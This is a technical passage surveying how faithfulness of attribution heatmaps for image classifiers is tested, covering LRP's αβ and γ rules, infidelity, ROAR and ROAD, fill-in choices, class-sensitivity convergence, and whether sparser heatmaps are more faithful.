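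infidelity = E[(φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

I is a random change to the image, φ holds the attribution per unit of change, and E is the average over many such changes. If the change removes pixels, φ · I is the sum of those pixels' scores. Lower infidelity means a more faithful explanation.

In the linear model, removing one pixel at a time gives the signed heatmap an infidelity of 0. Setting the −2 to zero raises it to 1.33 and taking absolute values raises it to 5.33, so this test does notice when someone discards negative scores. The three-pixel network shows how the tests treat heatmaps that differ only in how concentrated they are:

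| β | Heatmap | Gini index | AOPC | Correlation | Infidelity, single pixels | Infidelity, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.17 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 4, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 6, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The AOPC and the correlation are the same for all three heatmaps. Infidelity is clearly worst for the sparsest heatmap, but the ranking of the other two depends on whether one removes pixels one at a time or in pairs.

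Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. The gradient has the lowest possible infidelity when the perturbations are tiny changes to single pixels. When single pixels are removed, Occlusion with a one-pixel window produces the best heatmap. For a certain random choice of pixel sets to remove, the best heatmap consists of Shapley values, which measure each pixel's average effect over all orders of removal. The choice of perturbation can therefore determine which method scores best. For images, Yeh and colleagues prefer to remove whole squares, because the surrounding pixels contain most of the information in a single missing one.

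### Removed pixels make unnatural images

In all these tests, the network classifies pictures with holes in them, which it never saw in training. The class score may fall because the network has lost relevant evidence or because the picture is unlike those it was trained on. The score may even rise. When Klotz and colleagues covered part of a field in an aerial image with a black rectangle, the network's score for farmland went from 0.90 to 0.99.

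Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.7 per cent of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced 90 per cent of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the information needed to recognise the classes was still there.

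Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour and trains a new network from scratch on the result. If the heatmaps picked out the informative pixels, the new network should do badly. The researchers checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75 per cent of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

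Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the heatmaps explain the original network and the test uses a new one. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network used only one of them, the new network can switch to the other, and a correct heatmap scores poorly. The new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. For example, if a heatmap outlines a bird, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognize.

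ROAD, a later variant by Rong and colleagues, fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise (a form of imputation). This is meant to make the gaps harder to detect and retraining unnecessary.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias in both ROAR and ROAD. Blurring a finished heatmap cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. The comparisons covered three datasets, nine kinds of heatmap and three removal rates. Some of the gain could be real, since blurring can average out noise in a heatmap. But the shape of the removed area matters even when the heatmap is random. On photographs of birds, a retrained network had 71 per cent accuracy with half the pixels removed at random, but 28 per cent with one random rectangle of the same total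 area removed.

This bias affects sparse heatmaps. If a heatmap marks scattered specks, removing them leaves neighbouring pixels from which a network can recover what is missing. Such a heatmap will tend to do worse on these tests than one that marks a single compact patch, regardless of which is more faithful. The Gini index, as shown earlier, doesn't distinguish between the two.

### The fill-in value changes the winner

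In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, replacing the deleted pixels with a range of fill-ins, including black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill-in.

They prove that even in a linear model, the best method depends on how pixels are removed. If removal sets a pixel to zero, the score changes by the pixel's weight times its value, and gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion are all optimal. If removal adds random noise instead, the change depends on the weight but not on the pixel's value, and the plain gradient is optimal. Neither result shows that one method is more faithful in general, because the two kinds of removal test different things.

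Insertion gave a much more stable ranking across 11 fill-ins, but Picard and colleagues advise against relying on it. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far outside what the network had seen in training, whereas 80 per cent of the deletion score came from fairly natural images. The researchers suspect that insertion mainly favours heatmaps that bring the picture back to normal in the fewest steps.

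A good fill-in would remove information and still leave a natural-looking image, but none of those they tested did both. With most of them, the network still assigned a class with high confidence when the fill-in covered the whole picture. They propose generating, for each network, an image that leaves its second-to-last layer inactive, which achieves a better compromise. *Learn to Rank* (2026) takes a simpler precaution and averages the results over black, average-colour and blurred fill-ins. This makes the result less dependent on a single choice, but it can also hide disagreement if the fill-ins favour different methods.

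### Tests that contradict each other

Different tests can rank heatmaps for the same prediction in opposite orders. Suppose a network's score is the larger of two pixel values, and both are 1. A heatmap that marks only the first pixel does perfectly on a test that removes everything else, since the score stays at 1. The same heatmap fails completely on a test that removes the marked pixel, since the score should drop but still stays at 1. Sparse heatmaps are especially prone to this when an image contains redundant evidence, because they may mark one copy and leave out the others.

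Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can also occur between infidelity and each of these two kinds of test. They sort eight common measures into three groups, according to whether they require the scores to predict changes in the output, removal of the marked features to lower it, or the marked features alone to preserve it. Nothing in a heatmap shows which of these requirements it is meant to meet. In their view, no single measure is correct, and users must choose the test that fits their use of the explanation.

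Faithfulness measures sometimes disagree substantially. *DocXEval* found that, on models that read documents, AOPC and faithfulness correlation ranked attribution methods in much the same order. Sensitivity-n agreed with them moderately, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity did not correlate with the other measures.

*AgroVisNet* (2026), for example, applied Grad-CAM and a variant of it to a plant disease classifier and compared both with a random removal order on 200 images.

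| Test | The two Grad-CAM methods | Random order | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.932 and 0.925 | 0.902 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.356 and 0.340 | 0.225 | Lower |

The heatmaps do better than chance on the insertion test but worse on the deletion test. According to the paper, deletion scores are poor because the leaf fills most of the picture, so plenty of diseased tissue remains after a compact region is removed. Random removal may also have an unfair advantage in this test, because it scatters holes over the entire leaf and makes the image look unnatural sooner.

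### Random weights and planted evidence

Parameter randomisation tests heatmaps without altering the image. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and computed the heatmaps again. A heatmap that hardly changes can't be describing what the network learned. They concluded that several attribution methods were insensitive to this change. Klotz and colleagues found that, on satellite images, randomisation tests were more stable than faithfulness tests.

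The result depends on how one compares the two heatmaps. *A Note about* (2018), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, argues that Integrated Gradients appeared insensitive because of how they compared the heatmaps. If the comparison uses absolute values, two heatmaps that differ only in sign count as identical. Pixels equal to the reference image can also distort the comparison, since Integrated Gradients gives them a score of zero whatever the weights are.

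Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness. It shows that the heatmap depends on the weights, but that dependence could be entirely wrong. For example, multiplying every score in the heatmap by −1 would not change the test result.

The remaining approach is to build a case where the right answer is known. In the linear model above, the contributions are visible in the formula. For a deep network, researchers can plant a feature in the training data, as Delzer and Bender did with their watermark, and check whether the heatmap highlights it. But planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the network uses it, so researchers should first remove it from some test images and see whether the predictions change. Otherwise a heatmap would fail the test for correctly not highlighting a watermark that the network doesn't use.

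Another version joins several pictures of different classes into a grid and checks whether the heatmap for one class lies on the matching picture. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combined this test with deletion. Some heatmaps computed at the network's last layer did well on deletion but badly on the grid. The paper suggests that deletion based on these heatmaps removed squares in a regular pattern, which disrupted the network even though the heatmaps did not mark relevant regions.

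Like the localisation scores of Kohlbrenner and colleagues, a grid test that counts only positive scores can't show whether negative relevance on the other pictures is correct.

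## What experiments that vary the weight on inhibition found

Four studies published between 2016 and 2020 computed heatmaps for the same networks at different values of β. Heatmaps at β = 1 ranked pixels better than those at β = 0 and usually had more of their positive relevance on the object. In brain scans, however, they matched the anatomy less closely. When one rule was used throughout the network, the heatmap hardly depended on the class at either setting. Later studies mostly vary γ or test the rules on newer kinds of network.

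### Perturbation tests on photographs

In their 2016 paper on renormalisation layers, Binder and colleagues compared β = 0 and β = 1 with a perturbation test. They replaced single pixels with random colours, starting with the highest-scoring pixels, and measured the area under the curve of the class score. A smaller area is better. They used 5,000 images from ImageNet and 5,000 from MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs.

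A renormalisation layer, which AlexNet also used, divides each neuron's activation by a number that grows with the squared activations of its neighbours, so active neighbours inhibit the neuron. Binder and colleagues computed every heatmap in two versions. One ignored this inhibition and passed all the relevance straight through the layer, while the other used a Taylor expansion to give the neighbours relevance of the opposite sign.

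| Images | Inhibition by neighbours | Area at β = 1 minus area at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ignored | −49.1 |
| ImageNet | Counted | −50.8 |
| MIT Places | Ignored | −49.4 |
| MIT Places | Counted | −48.7 |

β = 1 won by about 50 points each time. The paper gives only differences for these two datasets, so one can't tell how large 50 points is relative to the areas themselves.

The paper ranks the ε-rule above both β settings at all three values of ε tested (0.01, 1 and 100). One column label in the preprint contradicts this ranking. The label describes a comparison of ε = 1 with β = 1, which would put β = 1 ahead of ε = 0.01 on MIT Places. If the column instead compares ε = 100 with β = 1, its numbers agree with the ranking and with another table in the paper. The ε-rule's smallest lead over β = 1 would then be only 1.6 points, on MIT Places.

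For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the paper gives areas of 37.1 for ε = 0.01 and 56.1 for β = 1 when the heatmaps did not account for inhibition by neighbours. When they did, the areas were 35.5 and 53.8. The paper gives no CIFAR-10 result for β = 0.

The results suggest that counting inhibition improved the ranking on these networks, and that matching its strength in each neuron, as the ε-rule does, improved it further. Results from the renormalisation layers partly support this. On ImageNet and MIT Places, counting inhibition by neighbours lowered the area by 25 to 36 points at the two smaller values of ε. But it made almost no difference under the αβ-rule, and at ε = 100 it raised the area by 5 to 8 points.

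Some of the ε-rule's lead may come from the test itself. Binder and colleagues describe the heatmaps at both β = 0 and β = 1 as smooth. A more finely grained heatmap scatters the replaced pixels, which can make the picture look unnatural sooner. Scatter can't be the whole explanation, since replacing pixels in random order on CIFAR-10 lowered the score more slowly than first replacing those with the highest heatmap values.

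### How much relevance lies on the object

Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the share of a heatmap's positive relevance that lies inside the box around an object. To give small objects more weight, they divided this share by the fraction of the image that the box covers:

µ_w = (R_in / R_tot) · (S_tot / S_in)

R_in and R_tot are the positive relevance in the box and in the whole image, and S_in and S_tot are their areas. An evenly spread heatmap scores 1. If a box covers a fifth of the image and contains half the positive relevance, the score is 2.5.

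The experiments used CaffeNet on about 15,000 image-class pairs from Pascal VOC, whose photographs often show several kinds of object, and VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The mixed rules in the table use the αβ-rule only in the convolutional layers. In the pixel layer, some of them add a "flat" rule, which spreads each neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs.

| Rules | Pascal VOC | ImageNet |
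|---|---|---|
| β = 0 throughout | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| β = 1 throughout | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| Basic rule throughout | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Mixed, β = 0 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Mixed, β = 1 | 2.48 | 1.80 (label unclear) |
| Mixed, β = 0, flat pixel layer | 2.60 | 1.70 |
| Mixed, β = 1, flat pixel layer | 2.72 | 1.90 |

The preprint labels two ImageNet rows "β = 1 throughout", with scores of 1.80 and 1.70. The higher score probably belongs to the mixed rules, which otherwise have no row, but the exact figure would need checking against the published table. Using β = 1 throughout beats using β = 0 throughout, whichever of the two scores is correct.

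The lead on ImageNet is small, partly because the boxes cover more than half of the average picture. Without the weighting for size, the share of relevance inside the box rises only from 69.9 to 70.6 per cent. On Pascal VOC it rises from 40.3 to 45.2 per cent.

Mixing rules across layers made a larger difference than changing β. On Pascal VOC, it raised the score at β = 0 from 1.49 to 2.66, even though the convolutional layers still ignored inhibition. When the layers near the output counted inhibition, β = 0 worked better in the layers below unless the pixel layer used the flat rule. With the flat rule, β = 1 did better, perhaps because the rule smooths the noisier heatmap that β = 1 produces.

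The basic rule beat both uniform αβ settings on CaffeNet but came last on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the VGG-16 result to that network's greater depth and shattered gradients. In deeper networks, the ε-rule gives nearly the same heatmaps as the basic rule, so its success in the 2016 perturbation test may not carry over to them.

A localisation score is evidence of faithfulness only if the network relies on the object. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues replaced either the box around the object or everything outside it with the average colour. Hiding the object lowered the class score more than hiding the background did, especially for small objects. This supports the assumption on average, but a network may still rely on the background in individual pictures. The localisation score also ignores negative relevance.

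### Alzheimer's disease in brain scans

Böhle and colleagues varied β in smaller steps. Their network had four convolutional blocks and two fully connected layers, and it correctly classified 88 per cent of 172 test scans as Alzheimer's disease or healthy. They computed heatmaps for the Alzheimer's class at five values of β, and the averaged heatmaps looked sparser as β rose.

They then compared the heatmaps with the size of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. If the heatmaps reflect this damage, patients with a smaller hippocampus should have more relevance there, which gives a negative correlation. Among correctly classified patients, the correlation weakened at higher β:

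| β | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with hippocampal volume | −0.560 | −0.562 | −0.525 | −0.457 | −0.361 |

In terms of shared variance, this is a fall from 31 to 13 per cent. Guided backpropagation showed no significant correlation (0.096).

Böhle and colleagues took this as further support for β = 0, which they already preferred because it showed small areas of damage and because they considered it easier to interpret clinically. But the test set included only 30 patients, some scanned more than once, so the differences between the five correlations are uncertain.

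More importantly, a heatmap can agree with anatomy without reflecting what the network used. If the network made little use of the hippocampus, a faithful heatmap would correlate weakly with hippocampal volume and so score poorly in this comparison. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that heatmaps have no ground truth and that a badly trained network may rely on something unrelated to the disease. They suggest removing apparently important brain regions and retraining the classifier, but did not do this. Part of the correlation may also come from the network's score, which LRP distributes as relevance. A patient whose shrunken brain leads to a higher Alzheimer's score therefore has more relevance to distribute.

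Sparsity also affected another of their measures, which divided each region's relevance by the average for healthy people to find regions typical of the disease. At higher β, the ranking of regions by this ratio became unstable, probably because some regions had so little relevance in healthy people that the ratio became very large. The ranking by total relevance was much more stable.

### Why β = 0 heatmaps barely change with the class

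If a network recognises both a cat and a dog in a picture, its heatmaps for the two classes should differ. Sixt and colleagues explain why they hardly do at β = 0. Each backward step from one layer to the next is a multiplication by a matrix Z, whose column j holds the shares that neuron j gives to its inputs. The heatmap is therefore

R = Z_1 Z_2 … Z_L · v = C · v

where v is the starting relevance at the output. At β = 0 none of the matrices has a negative entry. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector c. Multiplying it by any v gives a multiple of c, so all classes get the same heatmap up to its overall scale and sign.

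Suppose, for example, that each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other neuron in that layer.

| Layers passed | Relevance starting at neuron 1 | Relevance starting at neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.519, 0.481 | 0.481, 0.519 |
| 6 | 0.5007, 0.4993 | 0.4993, 0.5007 |

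Each layer reduces the difference to a third of what it was. After six layers, the two results are almost equal.

The proof tracks the widest angle between any two columns of C. Multiplying C by another non-negative matrix replaces its columns with non-negative weighted sums of the old ones. These sums lie in the cone that the old columns span, so the widest angle cannot grow. Sixt and colleagues show that the angle shrinks to zero if the matrices converge to a limit that has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. For non-negative columns, a right angle means that two neurons share no excitatory inputs.

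Networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices of the same sizes as VGG-16's layers, the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications. The simulation treated the convolutions as if each neuron took input from only one position. Real convolutional layers converge more slowly across the image, because neurons far apart share few or no inputs.

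Sixt and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network for CIFAR-10, using 200 images for each. They compared the heatmap for an image's correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen class, using a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical pictures. Methods whose matrices converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

They also replaced the relevance at a late layer with two sets of random numbers, propagated each set back to the first layer, and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two relevance vectors point in the same direction. At β = 0, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even on the small network, which had only six layers with weights.

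This lack of class sensitivity may do little harm in the Alzheimer's study. Sixt and colleagues argue that local image features are enough to predict the disease and that the scans contain no conflicting evidence, because the disease affects the whole brain. This argument is hard to reconcile with Böhle and colleagues' view that early damage can be very localised and that the healthy tissue around it is evidence against the disease.

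### Raising β does not guarantee class sensitivity

When β is above 0, the matrices contain negative entries and the theorem no longer applies, but the heatmaps can still converge. Sixt and colleagues found convergence on the large networks at α = 2 and β = 1, the most common setting with inhibition. They also tested α = 5 and β = 4, because random matrices in their simulation had converged for β below 4. At this setting, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the heatmaps were noisier. They conclude that the αβ-rule escapes convergence for large enough values, but that its heatmaps are "rather noisy".

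Another two-neuron example shows why negative entries are not enough. Suppose each neuron excites the neuron directly above it and inhibits the other neuron in the layer above. At β = 1, a starting relevance of (1, 0) becomes (2, −1), then (5, −4), then (14, −13). A starting relevance of (0, 1) becomes (−13, 14) after the same three layers. The two results are almost exact negatives of each other, so the choice of class mainly changes the sign of the pattern.

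The better localisation at β = 1 is compatible with this result, because a heatmap can concentrate on objects in general without distinguishing one object from another. Kohlbrenner and colleagues' score could hardly distinguish such a heatmap from a class-specific one on ImageNet, where each test image had only one labelled class.

### Replies from LRP's developers

Kohlbrenner and colleagues, who include several of LRP's original developers, attribute the αβ-rule's lack of class sensitivity to its separation of excitation from inhibition, which tends to mark the same features whatever the class. They recommend using the basic rule or the ε-rule in the layers near the output, so that the choice of class affects the relevance before the αβ-rule is applied. Their results on Pascal VOC fit this explanation, since a heatmap can score well there only if it separates the target class from other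 objects in the same picture.

Sixt and colleagues tested mixed rules with β = 0 and with β = 1 in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomising the network's weights changed the heatmaps, but mostly by making them stronger or weaker in different parts of the picture. The fine pattern within each part stayed the same, because convergence still took place in the convolutional layers. On ResNet-50, the mixed rules did not prevent convergence across the whole image. That network averages its last feature maps over all positions before the output, so the choice of class gives the layers below little information about location.

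These findings are compatible. A coarse change in strength is enough to move relevance from the dog to the cat, which is what a bounding-box score measures. But users can't assume that the heatmap's details inside the cat show what distinguishes it from other classes.

In a later reply, Zimmermann and colleagues, several of them at the Berlin institutes where much of LRP was developed, examined the calculation behind the heatmap instead of the heatmap itself. They treated relevance as a distribution over paths through the network. They randomised a network's weights layer by layer and measured the distance between the old and new distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no paths. The distance jumped when they randomised the first layer, then stayed close to its value for two entirely random networks.

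The heatmaps changed much less. On ViT-B/16, a network described below, the heatmaps at β = 1 kept a rank correlation of 0.454 (ignoring sign) with the originals after full randomisation, the highest of the methods tested. Zimmermann and colleagues concede that "the map-level failure stands". Their result shows that the backward pass does depend on the weights, but much of that dependence disappears when the paths are added up into one score per pixel, and a user sees only those scores. The ε-rule, which counts inhibition in proportion to its strength, doesn't fully prevent this either. Its heatmaps on VGG-16 kept a correlation of 0.341, possibly because they resemble gradient times input and so contain part of the image itself.

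Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, train classifiers to ignore the background by penalising any relevance that falls there. To save time, they propagate relevance from all the classes at once. In the signed heatmap, made with the ε-rule, positive background relevance from one class can then cancel negative background relevance from another, so a blank background may hide a bias. In the positive-only heatmap, made with β = 0, nothing cancels, but background features that count against a class don't appear. They therefore penalise background relevance in both heatmaps.

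### Tuning γ

The β = 0 rule has no parameter to tune, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) lists as an advantage over the γ-rule and the general αβ-rule. Users of the γ-rule must choose how strongly to suppress inhibition, and the best value of γ depends on the test.

*In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a master's thesis by Bermúdez Schettino (2022), tested 16 values of γ between 0 and 1 in each of two groups of VGG-16's layers, for 256 combinations. To compare them, he removed patches of 8 × 8 pixels and filled the gaps with colours estimated from their surroundings. When he removed the most relevant patches first, the best values were about 0.05 to 0.3 in the group nearer the pixels and 0.01 to 0.2 in the other. With the least relevant patches removed first, the best values were those closest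 to 0, where the rule counts inhibition in full.

Bermúdez Schettino explains that removing patches starting with the least relevant tests the negative scores, which a higher γ suppresses. But the two best heatmaps looked almost the same, and the best single combination for the second test had γ = 0.07 in both groups rather than 0. All 50 images came from one class, the axolotl, so these ranges are weak evidence for other images. He concludes that no setting is best on every measure.

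### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to set how much information each patch takes from the others. Attention needs its own LRP rules, but users can still choose β or γ for the many ordinary linear layers in a transformer.

In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) apply the γ-rule to transformers that reduce image resolution in stages. They describe the heatmaps at γ = 0 as noisy at the pixel level. Raising γ reduces the noise but biases the heatmaps towards positive contributions. They settled on γ = 0.25 for most layers and 0.05 for the deep convolutional part of one family of networks.

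Their formula strengthens positive weights, whereas the γ-rule described earlier strengthens positive contributions. The two rules give the same result in a ReLU network, but many layers in a transformer receive negative activations, and a positive weight times a negative activation is an inhibitory contribution. Suppose a neuron has two positive weights and its inputs contribute 4 and −2. Strengthening positive weights with γ = 1 doubles both contributions, so the inputs receive 2 and −1 times the neuron's relevance, the same as at γ = 0. Strengthening only the positive contribution gives 1.33 and −0.33. The same γ can therefore suppress inhibition to different degrees, depending on which rule a program uses.

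Nishankar and colleagues benchmarked 14 methods on 10 networks. They could not use faithfulness correlation to compare the methods, because hiding an important region often barely changed the networks' predictions and the scores were no better than noise.

Zimmermann and colleagues did find clear differences on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, when they removed pixels in order of their scores. They used 565 ImageNet images with exact object outlines. The table includes AttnLRP, which adds special rules for attention to LRP, and a sharpened αβ-rule, which sends more of each neuron's relevance to its strongest inputs and also adjusts the attention.

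| Method | Relevance inside the outline (higher is better) | Area after removing 20% of pixels (lower is better) | Largest change after small changes to the image (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.41 | 8.08 | 1.29 |
| αβ-rule, β = 1 | 0.51 | 6.97 | 0.17 |
| γ-rule, γ = 2 | 0.64 | 6.64 | 0.30 |
| AttnLRP | 0.64 | 6.43 | 0.46 |
| αβ-rule, β = 1, sharpened | 0.71 | 7.48 | 0.73 |

The plain αβ-rule gave the most stable heatmaps but did worse than the γ-rule and AttnLRP on the other two measures. The comparison is not quite even, because Zimmermann and colleagues tuned those two methods for localisation on separate images but kept the plain αβ-rule at fixed settings. It also doesn't isolate the effect of inhibition, since the table has no row for β = 0 and the methods treat attention differently. AttnLRP, for example, used a γ of only 0.05 in the linear layers, which gave inhibition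 far more weight there than the γ-rule did at γ = 2. But it also passes relevance through parts of the attention mechanism that the plain αβ-rule skips.

How a method treats a transformer's other parts can also change how sparse its heatmaps are. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) describes the AttnLRP heatmaps of a vision transformer as sparser and limited to a few patches. The position of each patch is a separate input to the network, and AttnLRP does not pass relevance to it. Heatmaps made only from the position inputs' relevance covered whole objects, such as a snake or a shark, and performed about as well as AttnLRP's. AttnLRP's heatmaps were sparser because it left out this relevance, with no change in the weight on inhibition.

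The sharpened αβ-rule put more relevance inside the outline than any other method in the table, but sharpening worsened its results on the removal test and the stability measure. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that sharper heatmaps can leave out evidence that the network used but that lies outside the object. With less sharpening, relevance spread to the surroundings and localisation fell steadily, while the results of the removal tests went up and down.

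## Whether a sparser heatmap is a more faithful one

In the 2016 perturbation tests, the sharper heatmaps at β = 1 ranked pixels better than those at β = 0, which might suggest that sparsity and faithfulness go together. The general argument for this has four steps:

1. A good heatmap marks only the pixels that the network used.
2. The network used few pixels.
3. A faithful heatmap is therefore sparse, and any further marks are noise.
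4. Of two heatmaps, the sparser one is therefore probably the more faithful.

Samek and colleagues come close to this position. They believe a heatmap should highlight the relevant parts of an image "and not more", but they treat sparsity as only a secondary criterion.

Step 1 covers only half of what faithfulness requires. A faithful heatmap must also mark all the pixels the network used, but a heatmap that marks only one of them passes step 1. Step 2 is a factual claim about a particular network and picture, so its truth can vary from one photograph to the next. Step 4 is the converse of step 3 and doesn't follow from it, because even if every faithful heatmap were sparse, a sparse heatmap could still mark the wrong pixels. For instance, cubing the scores makes any heatmap sparser without making its ranking of the pixels any better or worse.

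Step 4 is more plausible as a statement about probabilities. A sparser heatmap will usually be better if heatmaps differ mainly in how much noise they contain, but whether they do is an empirical question.

### Three methods in the same order

Samek and colleagues compared gradient saliency, deconvolution and LRP at β = 1 on 5,040 images from each of three collections. One was ImageNet, and the other two, SUN397 and MIT Places, consist of scenes. In all three, LRP had the highest AOPC, deconvolution came second and gradient saliency last. The average file sizes of the heatmaps, in kilobytes, gave the same order:

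| Images | Format | Gradient saliency | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| SUN397 | PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| MIT Places | PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| ImageNet | JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| SUN397 | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| MIT Places | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |

The agreement is weak evidence that sparsity makes a heatmap faithful. Every row compares the same three methods, so the three collections mostly repeat one observation. The methods also differ in much more than sparsity. Samek and colleagues say LRP does better than deconvolution because it separates positive from negative evidence and normalises the scores, which leaves less noise. Noise makes a file larger and the ranking worse, so noise alone could produce both results. The files also hold slightly different kinds of picture, because LRP adds the colour channels with their signs while the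 other two methods combine them with a norm.

Comparing the ε-rule with LRP at β = 1 would have been more informative, because the two methods are closely related. The ε-rule had a slightly higher AOPC, but the published file sizes don't include it.

File size also doesn't track faithfulness within a single method. With the same network, gradient saliency produced files of 183 KB on both SUN397 and MIT Places, but its ranking was at first clearly better than a random order on MIT Places and worse than random on SUN397. LRP's files were 154 or 155 KB on all three collections, yet it beat a random order by much less on the two scene collections than on ImageNet.

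### Evidence that fills the picture

Samek and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to the pictures, because cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. They add that overall image statistics can identify a class, in which case the evidence has no particular location. Klotz and colleagues' images of forest and farmland present the same problem. Step 2 is therefore a fair assumption for many photographs of single objects, but a poor one for scenes and textures.

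Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, tested a case where the background must matter. They trained a network on pictures of a pizza or a stop sign pasted onto a bedroom or a bamboo forest, with each of the four combinations as a separate class. Only the scene can distinguish a pizza in a bedroom from a pizza in a bamboo forest. For each pair of classes, they divided the average absolute score per pixel in the shared part of the picture by the average in the part that differed. A good heatmap has a ratio well below 1. They computed all the heatmaps with Integrated Gradients or a variant of it, using different reference images.

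| Reference image | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.71 | 2.44 |
| Nearest training image of the other class | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Many training images of the other class | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| Generated image of the other class | 0.46 | 1.03 |

When the classes differed only in scene, every version scored the object higher per pixel than the scene. A heatmap concentrated on the pizza could not explain the choice between two classes that both contain a pizza, however focused it looked. We can't determine from the ratio how widely the scores should spread over the scene, since the network may have recognised the bedroom by its bed.

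*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reached a similar result with real photographs of hand signs. It compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that gave sharper heatmaps, on 200 test images. The broader Grad-CAM heatmaps did better on all four faithfulness measures, including deletion and insertion. When the network saw only the region that Grad-CAM++ had marked, its confidence fell by 97 per cent on average. The paper attributes this to the network gathering evidence from the whole hand rather than from a few points. The masking result alone would be weak evidence, because any test that keeps only the marked region favours larger regions. Deletion and insertion don't have that bias, because they use only the order of the pixels.

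Step 3 also treats small scores as noise, but they may not be. Suppose one pixel contributes 5 to a class score and 1,000 others contribute 0.005 each. Together, the thousand pixels supply half the total score of 10. A heatmap that shows only the first pixel is very sparse, but it omits half of what the network used. One can test whether the small scores are noise by removing all thousand pixels at once and checking whether the class score drops by about 5.

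### A heatmap that is sparse because it hides something

Sparsity is most expected when an explanation compares two similar classes. Apples and oranges are both round, so an explanation of why a picture shows an apple and not an orange should leave out the shape. Shih and colleagues reason that such an explanation should highlight fewer features than one for "apple" alone, and that a sparser heatmap is therefore more likely to be correct.

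The method changes only the reference image. A generative adversarial network turns the input into a similar picture of the other class. Such a network learns to produce realistic pictures by competing with a second network that is trained to detect fakes. During training, the classifier under study also checks whether the new picture belongs to the other class. When the method is used to explain why a digit is a 0 and not a 6, the generated 6 keeps the C-shaped stroke that both digits share. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by the difference between the two pictures, so the shared stroke receives almost no score.

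The table shows results for three of the reference images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers. The AOPC covers the first 100 pixels, and the last column is a faithfulness measure based on altering one pixel at a time. Higher is better for both measures.

| Images | Reference image | Gini index | AOPC | Single-pixel faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | All zeros | 0.909 | 0.614 | 0.182 |
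| MNIST | Generated | 0.919 | 1.421 | 0.280 |
| MNIST | Many training images | 0.827 | 1.260 | 0.407 |
| SVHN | All zeros | 0.606 | 0.346 | 0.017 |
| SVHN | Generated | 0.783 | 0.921 | 0.270 |
| SVHN | Many training images | 0.615 | 0.878 | 0.548 |
| CIFAR-10 | All zeros | 0.565 | 0.298 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generated | 0.626 | 0.494 | 0.027 |
| CIFAR-10 | Many training images | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.054 |

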